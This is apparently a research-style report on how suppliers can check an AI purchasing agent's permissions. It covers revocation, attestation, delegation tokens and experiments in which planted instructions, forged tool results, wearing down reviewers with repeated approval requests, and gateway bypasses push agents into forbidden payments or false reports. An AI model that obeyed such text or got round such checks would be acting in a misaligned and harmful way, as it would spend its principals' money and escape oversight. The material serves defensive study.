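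With pushed events, Firm A notifies Supplier B without waiting to be asked. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a common way for organisations to send each other such messages. Each message is a signed statement that something has happened to a particular person, device, session or other subject, such as a session ending. The sender can deliver it at once or hold it for the receiver to collect. An event about the purchasing agent could prompt Supplier B's system to delete its saved `true` and query the registry again.

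The OpenID Foundation (2025) says that the framework lets systems communicate threats "instantly", but under the specification each deployment decides what the receiver does with an event. Supplier B could log the message, do nothing more, and still conform to the standard. The foundation is also working on a profile to help different vendors' products work together. According to its *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on 15 September to revise that profile and restart its reviews.

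A lost event is dangerous because the receiver may not notice it is missing. Microsoft's service relies on events and lets some tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual default of one hour. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If the event never arrived, an agent making 60 calls a minute could make 100,800 calls in 28 hours. Supplier B should therefore keep its cache lifetime short even if Firm A pushes events.

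Microsoft's service also doesn't support guest accounts, which organisations give to outsiders. Firm A's agent is an outsider at Supplier B, so Microsoft's results within one organisation may not apply to trade between two.

Telling an agent that a permission has been withdrawn reduces unauthorised actions but does not always prevent them. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the five language models tested, and fewer by the other two. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead with the action, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

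| Method | Longest use after Firm A's registry records the withdrawal | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Query before each order | The time between the reply and the recorded order | Supplier B has no answer |
| Reply saved for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Supplier B has no answer once the saved reply expires |
| Credential lasting 5 minutes | 5 minutes | The agent can't renew and has to stop |
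| List updated and downloaded hourly | 2 hours | Supplier B has an ageing list |
| Pushed event | The delivery time, if the event arrives | Supplier B may keep accepting orders unawares |

These figures exclude the time Firm A takes to record a revocation and any order already under way. For orders, a revoked permission keeps working for the shortest time when Supplier B combines a fresh query with a stand-in limit. Pushed events are most useful for everything else, where Supplier B relies on saved replies.

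### What the queries reveal

An OCSP query showed the certificate authority which website someone was visiting and from which internet address. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but Aas points out that an authority could keep it by accident or be forced by a government to collect it.

A query to Firm A's own registry reveals less, because Firm A already knows where its agent shops. The risk is greater if a specialist runs registries for hundreds of manufacturers. The specialist could tell from the timing of queries when a factory's orders drop, and a competitor or investor might pay for that information.

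A cache reduces the number of queries but not what each one reveals. If Supplier B downloads a complete list, the operator learns that Supplier B is interested in the list but not which agent it is dealing with. But anyone else who can download the list may learn which permissions Firm A has withdrawn, unless the list uses identifiers that outsiders can't recognise. Pushed events hide individual orders, but the sender has to know who subscribes, and a subscription suggests that the two firms trade.

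A short-lived credential reveals the least, because the agent presents it directly to Supplier B and the issuer sees only the renewals. A stapled reply works similarly, with the agent fetching a signed answer from the registry and presenting it with the order. Supplier B would then check the signature and the time. Since TRQP doesn't require registries to sign replies, the firms would need to agree separately to use signed replies.

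Under the TSPP draft, registries' logs should leave out raw identifiers by default, and higher assurance levels require operators to redact logs and allow access to the full data only in emergencies. An operator that follows these rules still sees every query as it arrives, but someone who later steals its logs should learn much less.

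## Which agent is asking and on whose behalf

Each reply from Firm A's registry is about the identifier `purchasing-agent-7`. Supplier B links an order to that identifier through its login check, which shows only that the sender holds a particular key. Firm A could have changed the agent's model, tools and instructions since it gave the permission, and the registry would still return `true`.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. It gives each agent exactly one identifier, which has to stay the same for as long as the agent's identity exists because permissions, delegations and audit records all refer to it. The model the agent runs on can change during that time.

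### Three changes behind one identifier

Suppose Firm A approved its agent in March, when it ran on a large model, and switched it to a cheaper model in June. The cheaper model confuses part numbers more often, but the agent's key and registry entry have not changed. *How to Count AIs* compares this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and asks when an agent with new weights and new instructions stops being the original. Supplier B doesn't need a general answer, but Firm A has to decide which changes cancel its approval.

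In the second case, the model stays the same, but someone changes its tools or instructions. A plug-in adds a web browser to the agent's tools, or a colleague edits the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every task) so that the agent pays extra for fast delivery. Each of the agent's orders still comes to less than $5,000, and the registry returns the same result as before.

In the third, Firm A starts a thousand copies of the agent for its year-end stocktake, all with the same login. Each copy may place orders of up to $5,000, so one order from each could cost $5 million. A daily limit would help only if it applied to the combined total of all the copies' orders. Firm A can stop every copy with a single revocation, but it can't stop just one faulty copy, because the registry has no separate entry for each.

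### Binding the certificate to the tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes certificates that stop working when an agent's tools change. Zhou calls this capability binding, and it has four steps:

1. Firm A lists each of the agent's tools with its name, version and permissions and a hash of its source code.
2. Software puts the list into a fixed order and format, so that the same tools always produce the same text.
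3. It computes a hash of that text, and Firm A signs the hash into the agent's certificate.
4. At each request, the party checking the certificate computes the hash again from the agent's current tools and refuses the request if the two differ.

If the plug-in adds a web browser on Wednesday, the agent's next order fails, even though its key is still valid. The order also fails if someone replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version.

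Zhou deliberately leaves an agent's memories and preferences out of the hash, since they change with every conversation. The formula also omits the system prompt, so the colleague's edit about fast delivery would pass. For closed-source tools, Firm A can hash only the public description, so the vendor can change the code behind it without changing the hash. Supplier B also needs a list of current tools, and if that list comes from Firm A's own server, a compromised server could send the March list.

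The check is fast. Verifying a certificate took 97 microseconds, and in a pipeline of five agents, all of Zhou's checks and records added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged in the pipeline and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. However, Zhou chose the attacks, and most of them directly violated the rules the system enforces.

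Ordinary maintenance also breaks the match. An agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 new signatures a year. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions in advance, which saves work but could let through a malicious update within the range.

Firm A may not want Supplier B to see its tool list. Zhou's alternative uses a cryptographic proof to show that the tools match the certificate without revealing them. Verifying the proof took 13.8 milliseconds, about 140 times as long, but still short compared with a typical tool call.

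A replaced model is harder to detect than a new tool. Zhou's certificate includes the model's provider, name and version, but a server can report these incorrectly. Zhou therefore also proposes replay, in which a checker reruns recorded prompts through the declared model and measures the share of characters that match the original output.

Zhou tested replay on nine models, with settings chosen to minimise random variation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly reproduced its own output, with an average match of 0.987, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.169. Outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average. The best single cut-off Zhou found was 0.146, so genuine output from Kimi K2.5 would often fail the test. Replay also needs the original output, so it can detect a replaced model after the fact but can't be used to hold a pending order.

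### Attesting the model, tools and instructions

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) also includes the system prompt. It uses attestation, which means producing evidence of what a system is running. In the software released by Nguyen and Husain, Firm A would write the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. Each order would carry a signed report of the agent's current set-up, and Supplier B would compare that report with the token.

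Firm A's server produces that report. An intruder who controls the server can make it report the approved model while running another. Special hardware could make the report harder to fake, but Nguyen and Husain have not built that part.

A separate simulation tested the effect of attestation in eight organisations, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid. Each attack ran 75 times (five language models, five wordings and three repeats), and a panel of models judged whether it had been stopped.

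| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | 0% | 100% |
| Replaced tool | 81% | 100% |
| Edited system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The 100% figures are unsurprising, because the check compares a recorded value with a current one and rejects any difference. In the replaced-model runs, the substitute was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and it completed the assigned task, so those runs show that attestation detects a change of model but don't show that it prevents damage. The simulation identified tools by module and function name, so code edited in place under the same name would probably have passed.

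The simulated check also ran inside the same process as the agents, without signed reports. Nguyen and Husain's results all come from the simulation, not the released software, so they did not measure how well a company can check an agent running on another company's server, which is what Supplier B would have to do.

| What Supplier B checks | New model | New tool | Edited instructions | A thousand copies |
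|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry and login | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts all |
| Zhou's certificate | Refuses, if reported truthfully | Refuses, if reported truthfully | Accepts | Accepts all |
| Nguyen and Husain's attestation | Refuses, if reported truthfully | Refuses, if reported truthfully | Refuses, if reported truthfully | Accepts all |

Kasselman and colleagues instead have the system that issues an agent's credentials examine the agent's software and surroundings before issuing or renewing them. If Firm A's credentials last five minutes, a changed agent can lose its access at the next renewal, and Supplier B never has to see the tool list. But Supplier B then relies on Firm A to examine the agent properly.

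### Registering an owner for the copies

None of these checks can tell a thousand identical copies of an agent apart. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that would make it unnecessary to do so. Identifiable people would own the A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued.

The paper describes two purposes of identifying an AI. "Thin" identity connects an action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity distinguishes AI agents by their goals so that the law can reward or penalise the right one.

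An A-corp would have a master key, held at first by an AI manager, which could issue narrower tokens. In the paper's example, a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. One may inspect the network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. A seller checks the token's signature and whether the purchase falls within its scope, without needing to decide whether the copies are one agent or seventeen.

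Legally, every action taken under the A-corp's certificate would be the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside his job, but an A-corp could not make that argument about one of its AI systems. Supplier B could therefore rely on a valid token without examining how the A-corp organises its agents.

But the owners would normally lose only what they had put in. If an A-corp with $3,000 in assets orders $9,000 of shaft couplings and can't pay, Supplier B could be $6,000 short. According to the paper, courts would probably hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little capital, but Supplier B would have to sue, so it would do better to ask for payment in advance.

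For thick identity, the paper relies on incentives. An AI manager that gives broad permissions to a system with different goals risks losing the A-corp's money and computing power, so it is expected to be careful, and A-corps with careless managers are expected to go bankrupt. This assumes that AI systems respond to the loss of assets much as firms do. Solving Supplier B's problem doesn't require that assumption, because thin identity is enough to establish who owes the money.

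### From employee to agent to sub-agent

A-corp tokens are a form of delegation, and Firm A can delegate without a new kind of company. A delegate may hold no more authority than its delegator, whether an employee is delegating to an agent or an agent to a sub-agent.

Zhou gives this rule a form that software can check. Each certificate sets four limits, and a sub-agent's certificate (the child) is valid only if all four conditions hold in relation to its delegator's (the parent):

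```text
child.max_tier        ≤  parent.max_tier
child.max_depth       <  parent.max_depth
child.allowed_models  ⊆  parent.allowed_models
child.max_rate        ≤  parent.max_rate
```

The first line limits how sensitive a login or key the agent may use. Zhou numbers the tiers from T0, the most sensitive, so `≤` has to mean "no more sensitive than". The third line requires the child's permitted models to be a subset of the parent's, and the fourth limits how fast the child can work.

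The second line uses "less than" so that a chain of delegation has to end. If the purchasing agent has a depth of 2, its sub-agent can have at most 1, and the next agent at most 0, so it can't delegate.

The four conditions don't cover money or tools. If the purchasing agent hands catalogue work to a research agent that has no ordering tool, the research agent could start a sub-agent that does have one. All four conditions can still hold, and each agent's tools can match its own certificate, even though the research agent has passed on a power to place orders that it never had. Firm A would have to add conditions for tools and spending limits.

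Each condition also compares only one child with one parent. If the purchasing agent may make 60 calls a minute, it can start ten sub-agents that may each make 60, for a total of 600. A $5,000 limit would multiply the same way. To prevent this, Firm A must divide a shared budget among the sub-agents or check every order against a common total.

### Token exchange and the IETF drafts

Supplier B also needs evidence of the delegation. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets an application act for someone without knowing her password. The application receives an access token, a piece of data that gives it limited access for a limited time. In 2020 the IETF published an addition called token exchange, which works like this for a bearings order:

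1. The employee signs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends this token to Firm A's authorisation server, together with a token that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks whether the agent may act for her and issues a new token for use at Supplier B.
4. The agent sends the order with the new token, and Supplier B verifies it.

The main contents of the new token could be:

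```json
{
  "sub": "employee-31",
  "aud": "supplier-b.example",
  "scope": "place-order",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. The standard also allows a token without `act`, in which case Supplier B would see only the employee and could not tell that an agent had placed the order.

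If the agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the server can put the sub-agent in `act` and nest the first agent inside it. A receiver may keep the nested names for its records, but under the standard it must base its decision only on the person and the current agent. Supplier B therefore can't refuse an order because it objects to an earlier agent in the chain. The server has to apply the limits when it issues each token, and the standard lets the server decide how much authority each token carries.

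Several drafts adapt these tools to agents. The one by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along. A working group on the identity of running programs has adopted it and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's IETF status page, last updated on 9 September 2026. The group is now responsible for the text but can still change or abandon it. The draft recommends ways to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol.

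Other proposals come from individuals and have no official standing. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) added a field to OAuth requests to identify the agent that wants to act for a user, but the draft expired in February 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), published on 30 August, uses token exchange to narrow an agent's authority. It also identifies which running copy of the agent is asking, which would help when there are a thousand copies of one agent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover delegation over more than one step. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) covers similar ground, and the draft was due to expire in August.

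Firm A can use token exchange today. But if it adopts one draft's way of describing an agent and Supplier B adopts another's, the two firms will have to agree on how to translate between them.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared computer. A compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could give the compiler a file name for debugging output. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file in that directory, gave the compiler that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records using its own permission. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

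Firm A's agent can make the same mistake. Suppose an intern with no authority to buy anything asks the agent in the company chat to order 400 bearings for delivery to an address he supplies. The agent places the $4,600 order, and Supplier B sends the registry its usual query about the agent.

The registry correctly returns `true` because Firm A has authorised this agent to order machine parts. The order is also within the $5,000 limit. But the query doesn't include the intern, so the reply would be the same if the head of purchasing had asked for the bearings.

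Attestation doesn't help either, since the agent is running with its approved model, tools and instructions. Kasselman and colleagues require developers to keep an agent's credentials out of the model's reach, so that planted text can't trick the model into disclosing them. But here nobody needs to steal the login, because the agent uses it on the intern's behalf.

With token exchange, the new token would name the intern as its subject. Firm A's server could refuse to issue it, or Supplier B could send a second query with the intern as the `entity_id` and ship only if both replies are `true`. Either check works only if Firm A's software attaches the identity of whoever made each request. An agent that places every order under one standing login loses that information before the order reaches Supplier B.

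Hardy's remedy was to have the requester supply the permission with the request. Firm A's agent would then have no standing right to order. It would need a permit from the employee for each purchase, and it could not order for the intern, who would have no permit to give.

Neither remedy protects against planted text that the agent reads during the employee's own task, such as the trade newsletter that led it to order unwanted bearings. The token would correctly show that the agent is working for her, and both queries would return `true`.

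One of Nguyen and Husain's attacks fits Hardy's pattern, although they call it unauthorised delegation. An agent at one organisation tells an agent at another to mark a student as graduated in the second organisation's records. Only the second agent has permission to write to those records. Identity, certificate and attestation checks made no real difference, and with all three in place only 16% of attempts were stopped.

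A further rule raised this to 71% by letting requests that began at another organisation read records but not change them. The rule worked because the simulation tracked where each request started, independently of what the agents wrote to each other. Software applied the rule only when an agent called the function for writing to the database, which partly explains why the figure stayed below 100%.

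The simulation stopped 51% of attacks that used planted text without any of its defences and 52% with all of them, because no rule addressed the content an agent reads. Across all 14 types of attack, the average share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, but that average includes some figures the researchers inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 types they tested at every stage, it rose from 40% to 80%.

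### A sub-agent at a third company

Suppose Firm A's agent can't find a bearing and asks an agent at Firm C, a sourcing company, to buy 400 of them on Firm A's account. Firm C's agent places the order with Supplier B. Supplier B can verify that the order came from Firm C, but it needs to know whether Firm A will pay.

If Supplier B asks Firm A's registry about Firm C's agent, it will probably get "not found", because Firm A's agent chose it as a sub-agent a few minutes ago and nobody has listed it. Firm C's registry may return `true`, but Firm C has no authority over Firm A's money. TRQP has no query to check whether Firm A's agent delegated to Firm C's agent, because ToIP postponed delegation to a later version.

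A token from Firm A's server could provide the missing link between the employee and Firm C's agent. It would list the employee as the subject and Firm C's agent as the current actor, with Firm A's own agent nested inside. Firm A's server would have to authenticate Firm C's agent before issuing the token, so the two firms would need an arrangement for doing that. Supplier B would also need a way to verify Firm A's tokens, even though the order comes from Firm C.

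The token would not show what Firm C's agent is running. Zhou proves a related limit for replay. If one agent in a chain can't be checked, successful checks on later agents show only that they processed its output faithfully. Suppose Firm C's agent runs an unapproved model that turns 400 bearings into 4,000 and passes the job to an ordering agent. Replay would confirm that the ordering agent did its work correctly even though the quantity was wrong.

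Nguyen and Husain's simulation attested only the first agent that a request reached, not the agents at any other office or organisation the request moved on to. At the boundary between organisations, it checked only whether the partner had been revoked, although its rules on reading and writing data still applied to every database call. The attestation check caught every replaced model at the entry point, but it would have missed one at Firm C.

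All eight organisations in the simulation ran in one process, and a single monitor, which Supplier B lacks, could see where each request had begun. Nguyen and Husain therefore did not need delegation tokens. Their attack runs involved at most two of the organisations. They write that in a real deployment, each hop should carry a signature and certificate, and the receiving organisation should attest its own agent.

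Until such a system exists, Firm A can list Firm C's agent in its own registry before the job starts and remove it afterwards. Supplier B can then send its usual query and get an answer from the company that will pay. Someone at Firm A has to approve each new sub-agent, which is practical for a few regular partners but not for an agent that picks a new sub-agent for every order.

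## What checks before execution stopped and let through in experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested a pre-execution check like Supplier B's registry query. A proper test would have a supplier query another firm's registry about an agent with some valid permissions and some withdrawn ones. It would count the forbidden orders the supplier accepted and the valid orders it refused. Existing experiments mostly test a narrower case, in which one party checks its own agent's tool calls against rules it wrote.

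### Tests with more than one organisation

Several projects have built parts of the missing experiment, which would measure what these checks stop and let through. Affinidi's *Trust elements* is an administrator's manual for the Trust Checks in its gateway, not a trial of them. Zhang and colleagues report that their prototype handled more than 29,000 queries a second without slowing down, but those queries find agents and don't check what an agent may do. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a working registry with a few dozen agents and leaves tests against large-scale attacks to future work.

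*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) demonstrates an exchange between two organisations. Organisation A evaluates an agent's request under its own policy and signs the result. Organisation B verifies the signature, rejects any result more than 300 seconds old and then makes its own decision. The demonstration shows that this exchange can run, but it does not show how often B would decide wrongly.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations that exchange certificates instead of querying a registry. When software checked for revocation, it stopped 93% of attacks from a revoked partner organisation, compared with 37% without the check. For expired certificates, the share stopped rose from 54% to 100%. The simulation ran in one process, so news of a revocation never had to cross a network.

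Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a four-party chain that handles a medical reimbursement. A client's request goes to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent, and then to an insurer's agent. Each agent signs its own request and passes on evidence of what the patient's agent authorised.

The checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered amounts and replayed messages. The remaining attack added the power to approve reimbursements to the authority passed to the hospital. The software accepted this because it checked who was in the chain, but not whether anyone's authority had grown.

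In a second experiment, the hospital's agent had the secret key that all the parties used to seal the evidence. The agent raised the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000 and resealed the evidence, and the insurer's checks accepted it. A signature that only the patient's agent could make would have exposed the change. A query to the patient's side would also have exposed it if the query included the amount, but TRQP lets a registry ignore the amount.

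All the checks together took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time. Donno and colleagues gave the parties each other's keys in advance. They left out revocation, so they didn't test how the insurer would learn that a permission had been withdrawn.

### The March 2026 contest

The best-known figures for a check on tool calls come from a public contest that Uchibeke ran to test the Open Agent Passport (OAP). Participants tried to talk a banking agent into transferring money, and OAP checked each transfer the agent requested.

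At Level 1, the policy allowed payments to anyone, with high limits. Participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). At Level 5, where the prize was $5,000, they failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke concludes that the policy, not the model, determined the outcome.

OAP was running at both Level 1 and Level 5, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the benefit of adding a check. At Level 1, OAP allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it because the policy permitted them. At Level 5, the agent's passport listed no payment capability, so OAP had to refuse every payment request, including legitimate ones.

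One passage in the March paper describes Level 5 as permitting transfers to approved recipients within set limits, but Uchibeke's later paper confirms that the capability list was empty and calls the zero "structural rather than empirical".

The contest shows that the software applied both policies nearly as written, and that nobody who tried got past the Level 5 check by talking to the agent. It doesn't show how well OAP separates forbidden payments from permitted ones, because neither level required much of that. Participants also chose which levels to attempt, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence.

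In a separate test of 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 77. Looking up the passport took about 20 milliseconds, applying the policy 15 and signing the decision 10. A version that ran on the user's own machine was slower, at 174 milliseconds, because it started a separate Python process for each decision.

### APort Vault

The later paper, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written during the contest against 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model received the attacker's final message alone in one run and the whole series of messages in another. In one condition, a simulated bank carried out every transfer the model requested, and in the other, OAP checked the transfer first. Some combinations were incomplete, but 225,964 evaluations finished.

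Uchibeke replayed each attack only at the level its writer designed it for. The table shows how often the models requested a payment when there was no check.

| Level | What the policy allows | Evaluations without the check | Evaluations with a payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 19,594 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 25,901 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One approved recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 15,969 | 0.1% |
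| 4 | One approved recipient, up to $1,000, with caps and an audit code | 34,972 | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 22,320 | 25.3% |

The check has to distinguish between recipients only at Levels 2 to 4, which allow some and forbid others. At these levels, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 evaluations without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. Among the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay method that finished in both conditions, this happened 105 times without the check and never with it.

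OAP achieved this while refusing only 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it examined. A forbidden recipient was the reason for 148 of those refusals. At these levels, the agent made a permitted payment in 25,370 evaluations with the check running.

Level 5 also includes the comparison that the March paper lacked. Without the check, the simulated bank made payments in 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations. But the prompt at this level told the model to call the transfer tool and said a guard would intercept the call, so the figure doesn't measure how easily attackers fool a model. More than two thirds of those payments went to the bank's own mailboxes. With the check, models often called the tool again after a refusal, and OAP refused all 9,385 calls.

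### How much the zero can support

A count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Uchibeke sets *n* to 790, the number of contest sessions behind the attacks, because one person's attacks resemble each other and shouldn't count as thousands of separate trials. This gives an upper bound of 3/790, or 0.38% per session.

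This bound is a share of sessions, so the comparable rate without the check is 3.0%, since 24 of the 790 sessions had failures. Those sessions had 140 failures in total, which is 0.18% of all 76,842 evaluations. Because that rate is per evaluation, comparing it with the bound can't show whether the check is worse than nothing.

Even without any check, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in fewer than two of every thousand evaluations, and a single session accounted for 67 of the 140 failures. Five of the 14 models never sent any, so the check had no forbidden transfers by them to prevent on these attacks, although Uchibeke says the attacks don't represent the worst an attacker could do.

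Most evaluations also didn't test the check, because the model requested either no payment or a permitted one. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes dividing the number of wrongly executed actions by the number of invalid requests that reach the enforcement point. By that measure, OAP's result at Levels 2 to 4 is 0 out of 187 calls, rather than 0 out of 69,297.

At Level 2, eight sessions produced 103 attempts containing a forged tool result, text written to look as if the bank's verification tool had already approved the recipient. These attempts led to 111 forbidden transfers across seven models when replayed as full conversations without OAP. None succeeded with OAP running, because it checks the recipient against the approved list without using the conversation.

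A replayed attacker can't respond to what the new model writes, so the experiment doesn't test attackers who adapt to each refusal. The Level 4 results come from a local version of OAP that required an audit code, which the published rules do not. Uchibeke acknowledges that the zero at that level is therefore not evidence about the published rules. Level 3 adds almost no evidence, since the models made only six transfer calls there with the check running.

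### The permitted payments at Level 4

The 79.4% at Level 4 includes every payment request, even those the policy allowed. The agent's instructions were to process transfers that had a valid audit code, an approved recipient and an amount within the limit. The agent could look up past transfers to the approved address and their audit codes, and a verification tool confirmed that address. An attacker's message therefore often led the agent to send money to the approved recipient.

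All 14 models requested payments at similar rates on the same 1,293 attacks, from 71.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 809 of those attacks, every model requested a payment and the approved recipient received it. Money went to someone other than the approved recipient in only 25 of the 34,972 Level 4 evaluations without the check.

Whether these payments count as failures depends on who had the right to request them. Uchibeke didn't judge that, and the policy had no rule about the person behind the request. A payment can pass every rule and still be one the firm never wanted, as with the bearings order prompted by the newsletter. An allowlist (a list of approved recipients) is better at preventing theft by outsiders than at preventing waste.

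### Checking who sent the message

In *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a user signs each message to the agent with a secret key. A gateway on a separate machine then checks each tool call against the permissions of whoever sent the latest verified message. The agent can't read or change the policy.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from incidents other researchers had documented with live agents. A model failed an attack if it made a dangerous tool call in any of five runs. Among the 14 models that faced all eight attacks, Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only three each. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused four. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model went through.

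As with OAP's Level 5, the policy guaranteed that zero, because every attack needed a tool reserved for the agent's owner and Kodathala had given the sender a different role. Kodathala acknowledges that the result follows directly from this setup, and emphasizes instead that it was the same across models that behave very differently without the gateway.

A second test tells us more, because it compares three kinds of check on the same nine incidents:

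| Check | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Signed messages plus rules on tools and parameters | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on parameters only, in the style of OAP | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five attacks that the parameter rules missed, someone without authority asked for an action that the owner could properly request, as when the intern asks Firm A's agent to order bearings. A rule that checks only the order must either allow or forbid it for everyone. However, Kodathala wrote and tested simplified versions of the rival designs instead of running the original software. Delegation tokens normally work alongside a policy engine, so their score of zero is weak evidence of how they perform in use.

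Signed messages don't help in the newsletter case, where planted text misleads the agent during the owner's own task.

Kodathala also found that the gateway could be bypassed. In tests with two agent systems, the developers' built-in tools for files, the web and the command line were still switched on, and the model used them for the sensitive action without ever contacting the gateway. This is direct evidence for the principle of complete mediation.

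### How detailed the rules have to be

A gateway that checks every call can still let harmful ones through if its rules are crude. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared increasingly strict rules on 13 office and industrial tasks. In each task, the agent read a document or web page containing a planted instruction, such as to email a secret or change a machine's settings.

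An allow-list of tools checked only which tool the agent called. Simple argument checks also covered the arguments in the call, and hardened versions handled disguised values, such as a fake address with the same ending as a trusted one. The strictest rules limited the agent to what the current task required and restricted where it could send confidential data.

The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The experiment tested each defence on 156 attacks per model and 78 runs of ordinary tasks.

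| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-specific rules | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Marked text and a detector, with no check | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |

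The models were no less likely to propose the attacker's call under the strictest rules. They did so in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the software refused nearly all of those calls.

The hardened checks did no better than the simple ones here because the models didn't try to disguise their parameters. In a separate test, Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 attack variants directly through the checks, without a model. The tool allow-list would have let through 27 of them, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-specific rules 1. Supplier B would therefore learn little about its rules by testing them only with unsophisticated attacks.

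All 14 attacks that got past the task-specific rules (two with the smaller model, twelve with the larger) occurred in one task. The agent had permission to write a pressure report, and the planted text made it write a false one. Checking the parameters more thoroughly would not have helped, because the tool, file and format were all correct and the rules didn't cover whether the report was true.

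The last row of the table shows a different approach, which marks outside text as untrusted and adds a detector, a second call to the same model that checks for planted instructions. With the larger model, this stopped every attack and did better than the strictest rules. However, Aljumaily and colleagues used fixed attacks, and an attacker who could revise the text until it passed the detector might do much better. Combining the detector with the task-specific rules stopped every attack on both models, but the smaller model then completed only 44% of its ordinary tasks.

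The task-specific rules scored nearly perfectly partly because Aljumaily and colleagues used the same list of authorised actions to write the rules and to decide which actions counted as violations. A real firm has no such perfect list. In a simulation with a fully compromised model, the researchers left out some rules at random. Average harm on a ten-point scale rose from 0.69 with every rule present to 1.62 with 80% of the rules and 3.21 with 60%.

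### Approvals and tired reviewers

People could judge some of the actions that rules can't, such as whether a pressure report is true or an order of bearings makes sense. But a manager who has to approve every order may stop reading them. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a bad request:

```text
chance of catching it = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k
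```

Here *L* is the average number of legitimate requests sent for approval per task, and *k* is the number of the attacker's earlier attempts and earlier approval requests. A fresh reviewer with no other work catches 90% of bad requests. That share falls to 74% at 0.6 legitimate requests per task, and to 36% after ten earlier attempts.

In the simulation, when human approval was the only check, a compromised agent managed a severe action, such as changing a machine's settings, in every run. It kept submitting variants of its request until one got through. Even when the simulation left out reviewer fatigue and the effect of repeated requests, the agent succeeded in 92.6% of runs. This is because small chances of error add up over many requests. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each bad request, independent of the others, the chance of catching all 25 requests is only about 7%.

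Limiting approval requests reduced severe actions. When software refused every request after the first in a run, severe actions fell to 17.3% of runs, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 99.5% to 95.4%. With two requests allowed, severe actions occurred in 37.4% of runs and completion of ordinary tasks hardly fell. At Firm A, an agent that kept asking its manager for approval would no longer be allowed to ask.

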